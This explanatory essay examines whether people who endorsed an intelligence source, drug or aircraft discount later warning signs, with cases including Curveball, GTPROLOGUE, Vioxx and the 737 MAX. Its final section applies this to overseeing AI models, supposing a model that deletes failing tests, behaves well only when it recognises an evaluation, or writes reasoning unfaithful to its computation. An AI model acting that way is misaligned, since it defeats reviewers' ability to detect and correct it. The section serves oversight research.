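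On 19 December 2002 an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. The division's group chief for the region argued against trusting him. She said nobody had vetted him, his reports had improved suspiciously over time, and he had become less helpful after he gained the right to stay in Germany. In her view, the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places. He could have learned some of the rest from published material.

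A weapons analyst argued just as strongly that the source was reliable, because his reports were detailed and technically accurate and another source supported them. She doubted that the group chief had read enough of the reports to judge.

The analyst won the argument. McLaughlin's assistant later called her the "master" of the case and said he looked to her for answers. His summary of the meeting played down the group chief's doubts. The assistant also knew that without Curveball, the case for mobile weapons would rest on one other human source and little else. The group chief said that when she took her concerns to the head of operations, James Pavitt, he told her the question was for the analysts. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that answer.

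The same thing happened before Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the claims to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin remembered asking the weapons analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances. Each time a doubt came up, the CIA's managers took it back to the analyst who had vouched for him. She knew the reports better than anyone, so it was sensible to ask her what they contained, but she was poorly placed to judge whether she had been wrong about them.

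How much the senior managers knew is still in dispute. The division head says he warned McLaughlin in person before the speech, and told George Tenet, the CIA's director, by phone the night before it that the German reporting had problems. Tenet denies that they discussed it. In a statement in April 2005, McLaughlin said that he had "absolutely no recall" of such a warning and that neither his calendar nor any written message contained a trace of it.

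McLaughlin also explained why he trusted Curveball at the time. An independent laboratory had found the designs workable, three foreign services had joined the Americans in judging the reports credible in 2001, and the Germans had allowed public use of the reports. Together, these reasons were weaker than they look, because all four services were judging the same man's reports, and a workable design shows only that someone could build such a factory.

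McLaughlin then asked why nobody had spoken up more clearly. He argued that if a German officer had called Curveball a fabricator, the division should have issued a formal notice and withdrawn at least some of the reports. He added that nobody had objected while officials gave briefings based on the estimate, or in the weeks after Powell's speech. McLaughlin had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it has some force. The official inquiry believed that he had heard of the doubts in some form, but found that they became less pointed in writing and as they moved up the CIA. An evaluator who gives a warning little weight may be responding reasonably to the softened version they received.

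#### What proved him false

In the summer of 2003, American analysts went to Iraq to look for the mobile factories. The people whom Curveball had named as designers of the programme had never heard of him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the programme had begun. He had described an accident that killed 12 people in 1998, but his family said he was abroad at the time.

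The investigators came from the same CIA weapons centre that had supported him. By the end of October they had concluded that his reports were "all false", but some of their colleagues and the CIA's managers disagreed. Most analysts stopped believing him in January 2004, when travel records confirmed that he had been abroad. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March, he couldn't explain the wall, and the CIA withdrew all his reports.

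The managers had some defensible reasons for waiting. They wanted the investigation in Iraq to finish and were still trying to get access to Curveball. Analysts also said that managers worried about how backing down would look to the CIA's leaders and the rest of the government. Managers with that worry may have already stopped believing Curveball.

The inquiry traced the error first of all to the strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons. That assumption would have affected even an analyst who first heard of Curveball on the day she saw the wall. The group chief, who hadn't vouched for him, judged him more harshly, but she had also heard about the lunch and had read fewer of his reports. Vouching for him may have made the analyst more confident, but the record isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of her belief about Iraq.

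### GTPROLOGUE, 1987–90

In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, sold the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States. Over the next eighteen months the CIA lost one source after another and did not know why. To protect Ames, the KGB set out to give the CIA false explanations for the losses.

In May 1987 a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, on the night train to Leningrad. Zhomov supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around the city. In a note he wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he would spy for the CIA in the hope of reaching America. The CIA gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

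Zhomov set the terms of contact. Every Friday night, Downing was to leave his car unlocked outside a restaurant or cinema from a list. On Fridays he chose, Zhomov would search the briefcase inside, as a surveillance officer might, and leave documents in it. Orleans found no sign that a CIA officer ever had a proper conversation with him.

In June, Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send the CIA a series of false volunteers. Volunteers matching his descriptions began to appear in July. He also supplied a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986. He said KGB surveillance had caught them all, helped by sloppy CIA methods.

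This information was true, but it was weak evidence that he was genuine. The KGB had created the false volunteers, so it could make his prediction come true whenever it liked. The CIA had already lost the arrested sources. A source controlled by the KGB could therefore supply both the prediction and the information about the arrests almost as easily as a real traitor could, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. After these first deliveries, he provided nothing that was certain to hurt the KGB.

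His rank also counted in his favour. In 1971 Burton Gerber, then a CIA case officer, had studied past volunteers and found no case in which the KGB had used one of its own staff officers as a false volunteer, because the damage would have been too great if the officer had really defected. The CIA's Soviet division came to treat this finding as a rule that the KGB never did so, though Gerber himself doesn't seem to have claimed that. If one in 20 false volunteers had been a KGB staff officer, a study of 30 false volunteers would still have had about a 21% chance of finding no staff officers. Ames had probably told the KGB about the rule, which it could then exploit.

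#### Doubts that never went away

By 1987 Gerber headed the Soviet division and Redmond was his deputy. Both were suspicious of Zhomov from the start, but they decided to use him as a source anyway. They reasoned that he would be very valuable if genuine, and that if he was false, his reports would at least reveal what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. They endorsed him only to the extent of agreeing to use him.

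The CIA still made large sacrifices to protect Zhomov. It accepted the volunteers he had exposed, knowing they were false, because turning them away might have led the KGB to suspect a leak. They soon took up most of the Moscow station's time. When a clumsy mistake showed that two of them were under KGB control, the station seems to have blamed poor KGB technique, even though Zhomov's main claim was that the KGB had become exceptionally good at this work.

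The division's counterintelligence officers wanted to ask Zhomov questions that a genuine source could answer. According to Orleans, some of the division's leaders resisted because sharp questions might "make him mad". When the officers did ask, they found his answers vague or improbable. Zhomov said he was saving his most sensitive information until he was safely out of the country. A frightened man might well do that, but Zhomov never asked when he would be leaving, which such a man would presumably want to know.

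Sergey Papushin, a former KGB colleague who defected in November 1989, identified Zhomov from a photograph and said that he was happily married and doted on his daughter. This was one of Redmond's four methods, a description of the source by someone from inside the opposing service. Papushin didn't know that Zhomov was a double agent, but his account contradicted part of the reason Zhomov had given for spying.

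By April 1990 the five people at headquarters with access to the case were taking a straw poll after every exchange with Zhomov. A majority thought he was genuine in only about half of the polls. That month the CIA decided to offer him an escape, which would force him either to leave the Soviet Union or to reveal himself as a false source. Zhomov agreed and supplied photographs for a passport. He was to travel to Estonia on 10 July and take a ferry to Helsinki.

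Zhomov had not arrived by 14 July. That night on the Leningrad train, a man, possibly Zhomov, slipped a note to the wife of Mike Cline, the new station chief. The writer complained angrily that the identity in the passport was too dangerous to use. In Leningrad the Clines were under heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly among the people following them. The division concluded that the KGB had controlled him throughout.

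The test worked because a real defector and a false one would act differently, and Zhomov could not answer it vaguely or put it off for long. But it came three years after the first meeting, and the delay did harm. In 1989 the CIA had dismissed information from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, partly because of what Zhomov had reported. The CIA did not begin to focus on Ames until that November, and he went on spying until his arrest in 1994. Orleans found no evidence that the CIA ever preferred Zhomov's account of its losses to the idea of a traitor, though the account may have gained the KGB some time.

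This case only partly fits the pattern of discounting. Gerber, who had accepted Zhomov in 1987, was still sceptical when he left the division in 1989. His successor, Milt Bearden, had inherited the case and resisted the counterintelligence officers' views, though he had doubts of his own. If vouching had been the main cause, Gerber should have been the more trusting of the two. Orleans suggests instead that officers were eager for a spectacular success, which would have affected anyone in the division. Because the CIA's files are still secret, his account relies entirely on public sources, some of which contradict one another.

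### Comparing the three cases

| | Englandspiel | Curveball | GTPROLOGUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the evaluator endorsed the source? | Yes, SOE's Dutch section sent the agents and relied on them | Yes, the CIA's analysts judged him credible | Only in part, since the division's leaders accepted him as a gamble |
| Did the anomalies reach that evaluator? | The missing checks did, but Marks's findings may not have | Yes, though senior managers dispute what they heard | Yes |
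| Did that evaluator give them less weight than a fresh one would? | Probably, but Marks knew more about coding errors | Possibly, but the group chief had different information | Unclear, and the successor was more trusting |
| Benign explanation | Careless or badly trained operators | Iraqi deception and an unstable personality | A source saving his best information until he was safe |
| What settled it | Two captured agents escaped | Travel records and a direct interview | He did not take the offered escape |

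The third condition is the weak point in every case, because either the doubters or the believers knew things the other group didn't. None of the services seems to have given the same file to an officer who had not relied on the source.

These cases are also famous because they went wrong. When an officer excused a hangover or a missed meeting and the source was honest, there was no scandal to investigate. Historians cannot judge whether the excuses were reasonable without knowing how often genuine sources behaved the same way, and intelligence services rarely publish that.

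Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The American officer who met Curveball in May 2000 e-mailed his worries about Curveball's hangover on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech. The e-mail seemed an obvious warning after the war, but it was about a meeting nearly three years earlier, and the officer conceded that he had seen Curveball only once.

### When services trusted nobody

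James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence until 1974, made the opposite mistake. From the early 1960s he believed that the KGB had a spy high in the CIA and that almost every Soviet volunteer or defector was probably false. Redmond later wrote that this belief paralysed the agency's work against the Soviet bloc. In a 1971 study that was partly a response to it, Gerber reviewed the volunteers Angleton had condemned and correctly concluded that most had probably been genuine.

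The best-known dispute was over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, a few months after President Kennedy's assassination. Nosenko said the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, the assassin, who had lived in the Soviet Union. CIA officers suspected the KGB had sent him to say so. They held him for more than three years, much of that time in solitary confinement, and looked for contradictions in his story. The agency later accepted him as genuine and employed him as a consultant.

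People can become as attached to having exposed a source as to having vouched for one. Tennent Bagley, one of the first CIA officers to meet Nosenko, believed him in 1962 but changed his mind after comparing Nosenko's story with that of an earlier defector. No later evidence changed his mind again, and he still argued in a 2007 book that Nosenko was false.

The CIA then overcorrected. Redmond says the reaction against Angleton in the mid-1970s destroyed the agency's counterintelligence and allowed sources controlled by the other side to flourish. He says officers refused to believe that their own sources could be false, "particularly when promotions were involved". He was describing what he had seen and did not compare these officers with others who had inherited their sources. The agency began developing a formal system for reviewing its sources in 1987 and introduced it in 1991, after the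 failures of the 1980s. Gerber's research had corrected Angleton's error, but the rule his colleagues drew from it made Zhomov easier to believe.

Britain also swung toward suspicion after the Englandspiel. SOE had trusted captured radios for more than a year, but when Dourlein and Ubbink escaped and told the truth, the British kept them in prison until after the Normandy landings. The British then came to suspect the whole Dutch resistance. When the Allies tried to seize a series of bridges in the Netherlands in September 1944, commanders ordered the British airborne division at the head of the operation not to cooperate with the resistance. The resistance could have provided the information and working communications that the division badly needed, and the division withdrew after heavy losses.

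## Do regulators and certifiers overlook faults in what they approved?

Regulators sign and date their approvals, so an inquiry can often establish when warnings reached them, what they decided and what reasons they gave. Intelligence services seldom leave such a clear record. Some regulators also have a separate office that studies products already on sale. Its staff didn't approve those products, so they can act as fresh evaluators.

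### Vioxx, 1999–2004

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, partly because it caused fewer stomach ulcers than ibuprofen. The agency's Office of New Drugs approves medicines and also decides what to do if they later prove dangerous. Its Office of Drug Safety monitors medicines on the market, but at the time it could only give advice.

The main warning came in November 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients who took a high dose of Vioxx had five times the heart attack risk of those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, said that its drug was safe and that naproxen protected the heart.

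VIGOR could not rule out the benign explanation that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, because none of the patients took a placebo. But to account for the whole difference between the two drugs, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. In 2002 one large study found that high-dose Vioxx doubled the risk, and another found that naproxen did not change it.

In April 2002, 17 months after the VIGOR results, the FDA approved a new label. It described the extra heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the high dose, but not in the "Warnings" section. The label also reported a trial in Alzheimer's patients that had found no added risk compared with a placebo after 14 months.

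David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's safety office, was meanwhile studying patients of a large Californian health insurer. He found that the risk of heart attack and sudden death was 3.7 times as high with high-dose Vioxx as with Celebrex, its main competitor, and 1.5 times as high with the low dose. In August 2004 he drafted a conference poster that recommended against any use of the high dose. The FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis that same month.

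In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told a Senate committee how his colleagues at the FDA had reacted to his study of Vioxx's effect on the heart. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an e-mail that he change his conclusions, since the agency was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. On 22 September the head of the office that had reviewed Vioxx asked why he had even thought to do the study, since the label already covered the matter. Eight days later Merck withdrew the drug because a trial in people at risk of colon polyps had shown more heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo, starting after 18 months of use. Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States.

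He blamed the approvers' attachment to their own decision: "They approved the drug so there can't possibly be anything wrong with it."

At the same hearing, Kweder (2004), deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, defended the agency and her own office in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*. She said that studies of patients' records had given conflicting results, and that the drug's effect was hard to separate from those of smoking, diabetes and other causes of heart disease. The FDA had therefore waited for long-term placebo-controlled trials and required Merck to submit the heart data from them. In her account, the withdrawal resulted from the agency's vigilance. She also said that scientists in both offices had questioned Graham's methods, and that he had changed his conclusions voluntarily.

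Graham and Kweder even disagreed about what the pre-approval evidence showed. Graham said one early study had found nearly seven times the heart attack risk with low-dose Vioxx, while Kweder said data on about 5,000 patients had shown no increase. Both statements could be true if only a few people in the early study had heart attacks.

Kweder had a point about the placebo trials. The Alzheimer's results were reassuring, and if the danger appears only after 18 months, a 14-month check would miss it. But an office can warn people while it waits for better data. According to Graham, by September 2004 the senior officials at the meeting didn't think any safety problem remained, which makes it harder to argue that they were only waiting for better data.

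The safety office where Graham worked is the best comparison available, and it doesn't clearly support his explanation. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a 2001 analysis by the office of reports of heart problems among Vioxx users. The staff concluded that the data could not establish that the drug was responsible, because so many users were elderly and already at high risk. In September 2004 a senior manager in the same office called Graham's study "a scientific rumor".

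Graham considered the managers of the safety office the second greatest obstacle to action, after the approvers. He thought they were trying to please the more powerful office. They may simply have found his evidence weak. In either case, they were not defending their own decision, because they had not approved Vioxx.

Graham wasn't a neutral judge either. During his career he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs, and 10 of them had left the market. That record suggests good judgement, but it also gave him a reputation for finding dangerous drugs. At the hearing he named five more drugs that worried him. Steven Galson, who headed the FDA's drug centre, replied that all five were "safe and effective" (Los Angeles Times, 2004). One of them, the painkiller Bextra, left the market five months later.

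### When the two offices disagreed

GAO examined how the FDA handled Bextra and several other medicines. In each case, at least some FDA staff wanted stronger action than the agency took at first.

| Medicine | What some staff wanted | First response | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra, for pain | A boxed warning about severe skin reactions, March 2004 | The approving office disagreed for about five months | Withdrawn, April 2005 |
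| Antidepressants for children | Advice against all but one of them, early 2004 | The approving office sought an outside review | FDA requested a boxed warning, October 2004 |
| Arava, for arthritis | Withdrawal because of liver damage, 2002 | The approving office disputed the cases | Stayed on sale with stronger warnings |
| Propulsid, for heartburn | Stronger action over heart problems, 1997 | The agency sought further label changes | Withdrawn, March 2000 |

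In 2002, the office that had approved Bextra heard from the manufacturer about severe skin reactions to the drug, asked for an analysis of them, and updated the label that year. Safety staff later found that the risk of these reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs, and they recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind that a US drug label can carry. The approving office asked them for another analysis, comparing Bextra with several similar drugs, and then accepted the recommendation. This looks like the delay that an endorsement effect would cause, but the office's earlier response to the same risk counts against that explanation.

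The dispute over antidepressants was more serious. In February 2004, the approving office stopped a scientist from the safety office from presenting his analysis to a committee of outside experts. He had concluded that the drugs were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The approving office considered his conclusion premature because the manufacturers might have classified the cases inconsistently. Outside experts reclassified the cases, and in October the FDA asked for boxed warnings. The directors of the drug centre and the approving office later told GAO that keeping him from presenting had been a mistake.

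In the other two cases, the disagreement didn't divide the people who had approved the drug from those who hadn't. Managers in the safety office joined the approving office in rejecting their own staff's advice on Arava. Over Propulsid, people in both offices wanted stronger action. In 2005, two committees of outside experts, meeting mainly to discuss the heart risks of painkillers, recommended that Bextra stay on the market. The FDA, which had approved Bextra, was stricter than these advisers and asked the manufacturer to withdraw it a few months later.

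The offices did sometimes disagree, but their staff had been trained to trust different evidence. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of its 2006 review of drug safety, explains that most reviewers of new drugs were physicians used to randomised trials, who often considered studies of patients' records "soft" and unconvincing. The epidemiologists in the safety office worked with such studies every day and gave them much more weight. A physician from the approving office might therefore have doubted Graham's study even if another agency had approved Vioxx.

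The approving office was also under pressure to work quickly. More than half of its budget came from fees that drug companies paid in return for faster reviews. In a government survey of 401 reviewers, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations. The Institute of Medicine mentioned the sunk cost effect as a possible problem at the FDA, but its evidence was mostly critics' concerns and staff accounts of pressure. It didn't test whether reviewers judged drugs more favorably because they had approved them.

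The law caused delays too. The FDA could withdraw its approval of a drug, but it had no explicit power to order a new label and had to negotiate the wording with the manufacturer. Such negotiations may have taken up some of the 17 months before the new Vioxx label. In September 2007, Congress gave the agency new powers over drug safety. *A New Paradigm for Drug Safety* notes that these included the power to require safety studies and label changes.

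Graham also criticised the FDA's standard of proof, saying that the agency acted on a danger only when it was at least 95% certain. He compared this to calling a pistol unloaded until 95 of its 100 chambers hold bullets. The comparison is inexact, because the usual statistical test measures how often chance alone would produce such a result, not how likely the drug is to be harmful. But the test can still lead officials to ignore useful evidence.

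Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, and a trial with two equal groups records 12 heart attacks. For the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, at least ten of them must be in the group taking the drug, and the chance of that is only 18%. A result of eight in the drug group and four in the other would not be significant, though it is about twice as likely if the drug doubles the risk as if it is harmless. Three trials with that result would together be nearly eight times as likely if the drug doubles the risk. An official who tested each trial separately would ignore all three, even if she had never approved a drug.

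A large study could show how much delay is due to having approved the drug. It would compare when approving and separate offices first judged that each of many safety warnings required action. The FDA wasn't keeping the records for this. When GAO asked the safety office for a summary of its recommendations from 2004, the office couldn't provide one because it hadn't tracked them. The delays of five months over Bextra and eight months over antidepressants are rough measurements from two cases, and GAO warned against generalising from the drugs it studied. Both cases also involve recommendations that turned out to be right.

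### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2017–19

Aircraft regulators usually approve a new version of an existing aircraft by amending its certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 MAX this way on 8 March 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), it was the twelfth derivative of the 737.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling this to their flight manuals. Boeing began to redesign the software, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

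The FAA recognized that the crash could be followed by others. Its risk analysis from that December, which the House committee made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years, or about one every three years. The agency was relying on pilots to follow the new instructions until the software was ready. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

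At a rate of one crash every three years, the chance of another within the 14 weeks after the analysis would have been less than 9%. It should have been lower still, because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet and the pilots now had instructions. The second crash was therefore strong evidence that the FAA had either underestimated the danger or expected too much of the pilots.

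The FAA accepted that the software was dangerous but was too confident in its temporary remedy, which is different from dismissing an anomaly. Officials may have been more willing to believe that a warning to pilots would be enough because they had certified the aircraft. But they also had a large industry to consider, and grounding an aircraft is far more disruptive than changing a manual.

The days after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash allow a rough comparison between the FAA and other regulators. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA said it still had no basis for doing so, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. The foreign regulators had also allowed the aircraft to fly, but they had relied heavily on the FAA's certification. An endorsement effect might explain the delay of one or two days, but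 a stricter standard of evidence, or reluctance to ground the country's most important export aircraft, could explain it equally well.

The official investigation put more emphasis on how the aircraft had won approval. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the House committee's main causes as including production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design and its performance, and a culture of concealment. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and hidden the existence of MCAS from pilots.

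If the FAA lacked that information when it certified the aircraft, it couldn't have discounted it. But the committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan. Neither the concealment nor the poor oversight explains why the FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, when the agency knew about MCAS and had estimated the risk.

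### Nimrod and the safety case, 2001–06

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he concluded that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all played a crucial part, and that earlier incidents should have been a "wake up call".

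The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case that was supposed to find such dangers. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and whoever signs it endorses the system. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's Nimrod team drew up this one, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

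He blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, and the fleet had flown with all three for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began. If the three flaws together destroyed one aircraft every 40 years on average, the chance of no loss in 12 years would be 74%. A safe fleet would then be only 1.35 times as likely to have a clean record as a fleet with that loss rate.

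The assumption also affected how the team worked. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "archaeological" because the team dug up old design documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe. The team wasn't looking for gaps in the aircraft's safety. A favourable conclusion from such an exercise is weak evidence of safety. If a team working this way would approve 98% of safe aircraft and 90% of dangerous ones, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09 in favour of safety. But the exercise produced a thick file that few people would have had time to check, and that file could easily look like much stronger evidence.

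The Nimrod failure is closer to confirmation bias, or to the gradual acceptance of risk that Vaughan found at NASA, than to an endorsement effect, in which people defend their own earlier approval. The safety case began three decades after the first design flaw, so many of the people who had accepted the original design would have left their jobs by then. The belief that the Nimrod was safe had also spread well beyond them. QinetiQ, whose role was to give independent advice, failed to ask the questions that might have exposed the problem.

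Haddon-Cave's main criticism was that the team missed the key dangers, which suggests that much of the problem was that they failed to look for them, rather than discounting them.

Lack of money and attention probably made this more likely. In a speech that the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that major reorganisation and funding cuts had distracted the ministry between 2000 and 2005, a period that covers most of the time the team spent on the safety case. He also blamed failures of leadership, culture and priorities.

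Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would have less reason to assume the system was safe. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and rejected the other four, including the new name.

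## Do people who oversee AI models discount their errors?

Unlike an approved drug, whose formula stays the same, an AI model can change through updates while the reviewer's memo approving it stays on file. Suppose she was 95% confident that the original model was sound, and each update has a one in ten chance of making a sound model unsound. After three updates that repair nothing, she should be only about 69% confident that the current model is sound, even if she has seen no anomalies. Similarly, SOE had vouched for Lauwers when he was free and kept trusting his messages after the Germans captured him.

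Learned systems do odd things even when nothing is seriously wrong, so benign explanations are often true. If a sound model does something odd in 20% of jobs and an unsound one in 30%, a single odd job is only 1.5 times as likely from the unsound model, and dismissing it does little harm. But 30 odd jobs in 100 are about 17 times as likely from the unsound model. A reviewer who explains away each odd job as it arrives and keeps no tally will never notice this accumulated evidence.

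A reviewer may also be unable to follow a model's proof or long program well enough to recognise an anomaly in it, whereas CIA officers could at least understand what Zhomov told them.

In other ways a model is much easier to investigate than a spy. Some of the CIA's leaders resisted asking Zhomov sharp questions for fear of angering him. The reviewer can ask copies of the model the same question a thousand times, in separate conversations, without offending anyone. She can also rerun the job that went wrong. If the model deletes a failing test in one job out of ten, 50 reruns have a 99.5% chance of showing it at least once.

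Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is evaluating it, weakens this advantage. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly behave differently in evaluations, and their warning applies to the reruns as much as to the tests that led to the original endorsement. If the model recognises nine out of ten reruns as tests and behaves well in those, the chance that 50 reruns will show a deletion falls to about 40%.

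Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reviewer can read it. But the written steps are another output of the same system, and they may not match the computation that produced the answer. Reasoning that looks bad is stronger evidence than reasoning that looks good. Suppose sound models give an innocent reason for deleting a test 99% of the time, and unsound ones 90% of the time. An innocent reason is then only 1.1 times as likely to come from a sound model as from an unsound one, while an incriminating reason is ten times as likely to come from an unsound model.

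### Checking answers on unfamiliar subjects

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can check AI models that have more knowledge than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the chance that each of two possible answers was right, read an answer from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its actual score was 75%. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate.

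The research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases.

Someone can reason correctly and still become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a search turns up evidence against 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer should become 80% confident if she finds no such evidence and 33% confident if she does. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they misread what they found or made too much of finding nothing. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

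All the participants saw the model's answer, so nobody knows how people would have done researching the same questions without it. The model was wrong on only 12 questions, and online sources may be misleading about those. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

Their planned comparison tested a possible remedy. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which the same model wrote to help them check its answer. They got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A participant who accepted every answer without doing any research would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours.

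Recchia and colleagues suspect that an earlier success in scalable oversight owed less to people checking the model's answers than it seemed. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better on hard questions than people without the model or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reread the conversations, they found that participants did best on questions of factual knowledge when they didn't consult the model, and that their accuracy on these questions fell as the conversations grew longer. This would happen if participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

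Deferring in this way can look like good oversight. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answers on the rest, where it is right 60% of the time, will score 72%. She scores higher than the model but catches none of its errors on the questions she couldn't answer herself.

People may rely on a model even when they have no reason to think it knows the answer. Valerio Capraro and other researchers asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, people working alone got 27.5% right, while those who could consult the AI got 9.2% right. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with it declined 6%. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

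None of these participants had chosen or approved the model, so Capraro's experiments show only automation bias. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues show automation bias, or participants' confirmation bias about a belief the researchers had given them.

### Does it matter that the mistake came from an AI?

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people treat an AI's mistakes differently from a person's by attributing the same mistakes to one or the other. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise, a list marking its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the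 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points away, a gap about 14% larger. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

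Both groups left much of the harsh error uncorrected, although the list made the fair grade easy to work out. The AI label made this tendency somewhat worse, but most of the apparent deference to a machine in this experiment was deference to an existing grade, regardless of its source.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's whether the grade was harsh or lenient, but the gap was smaller for harsh grades. They also gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

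The deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so it isn't certain that they differ.

The teachers judged one exercise each and never learned whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), each physician decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and saw immediately after each decision whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled the patients as either highly or less sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, on both groups. At the end, the physicians judged how effective the drug was for each group.

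In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered either way.

| Drug | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Judged effectiveness, 0–100 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
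| Does nothing | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

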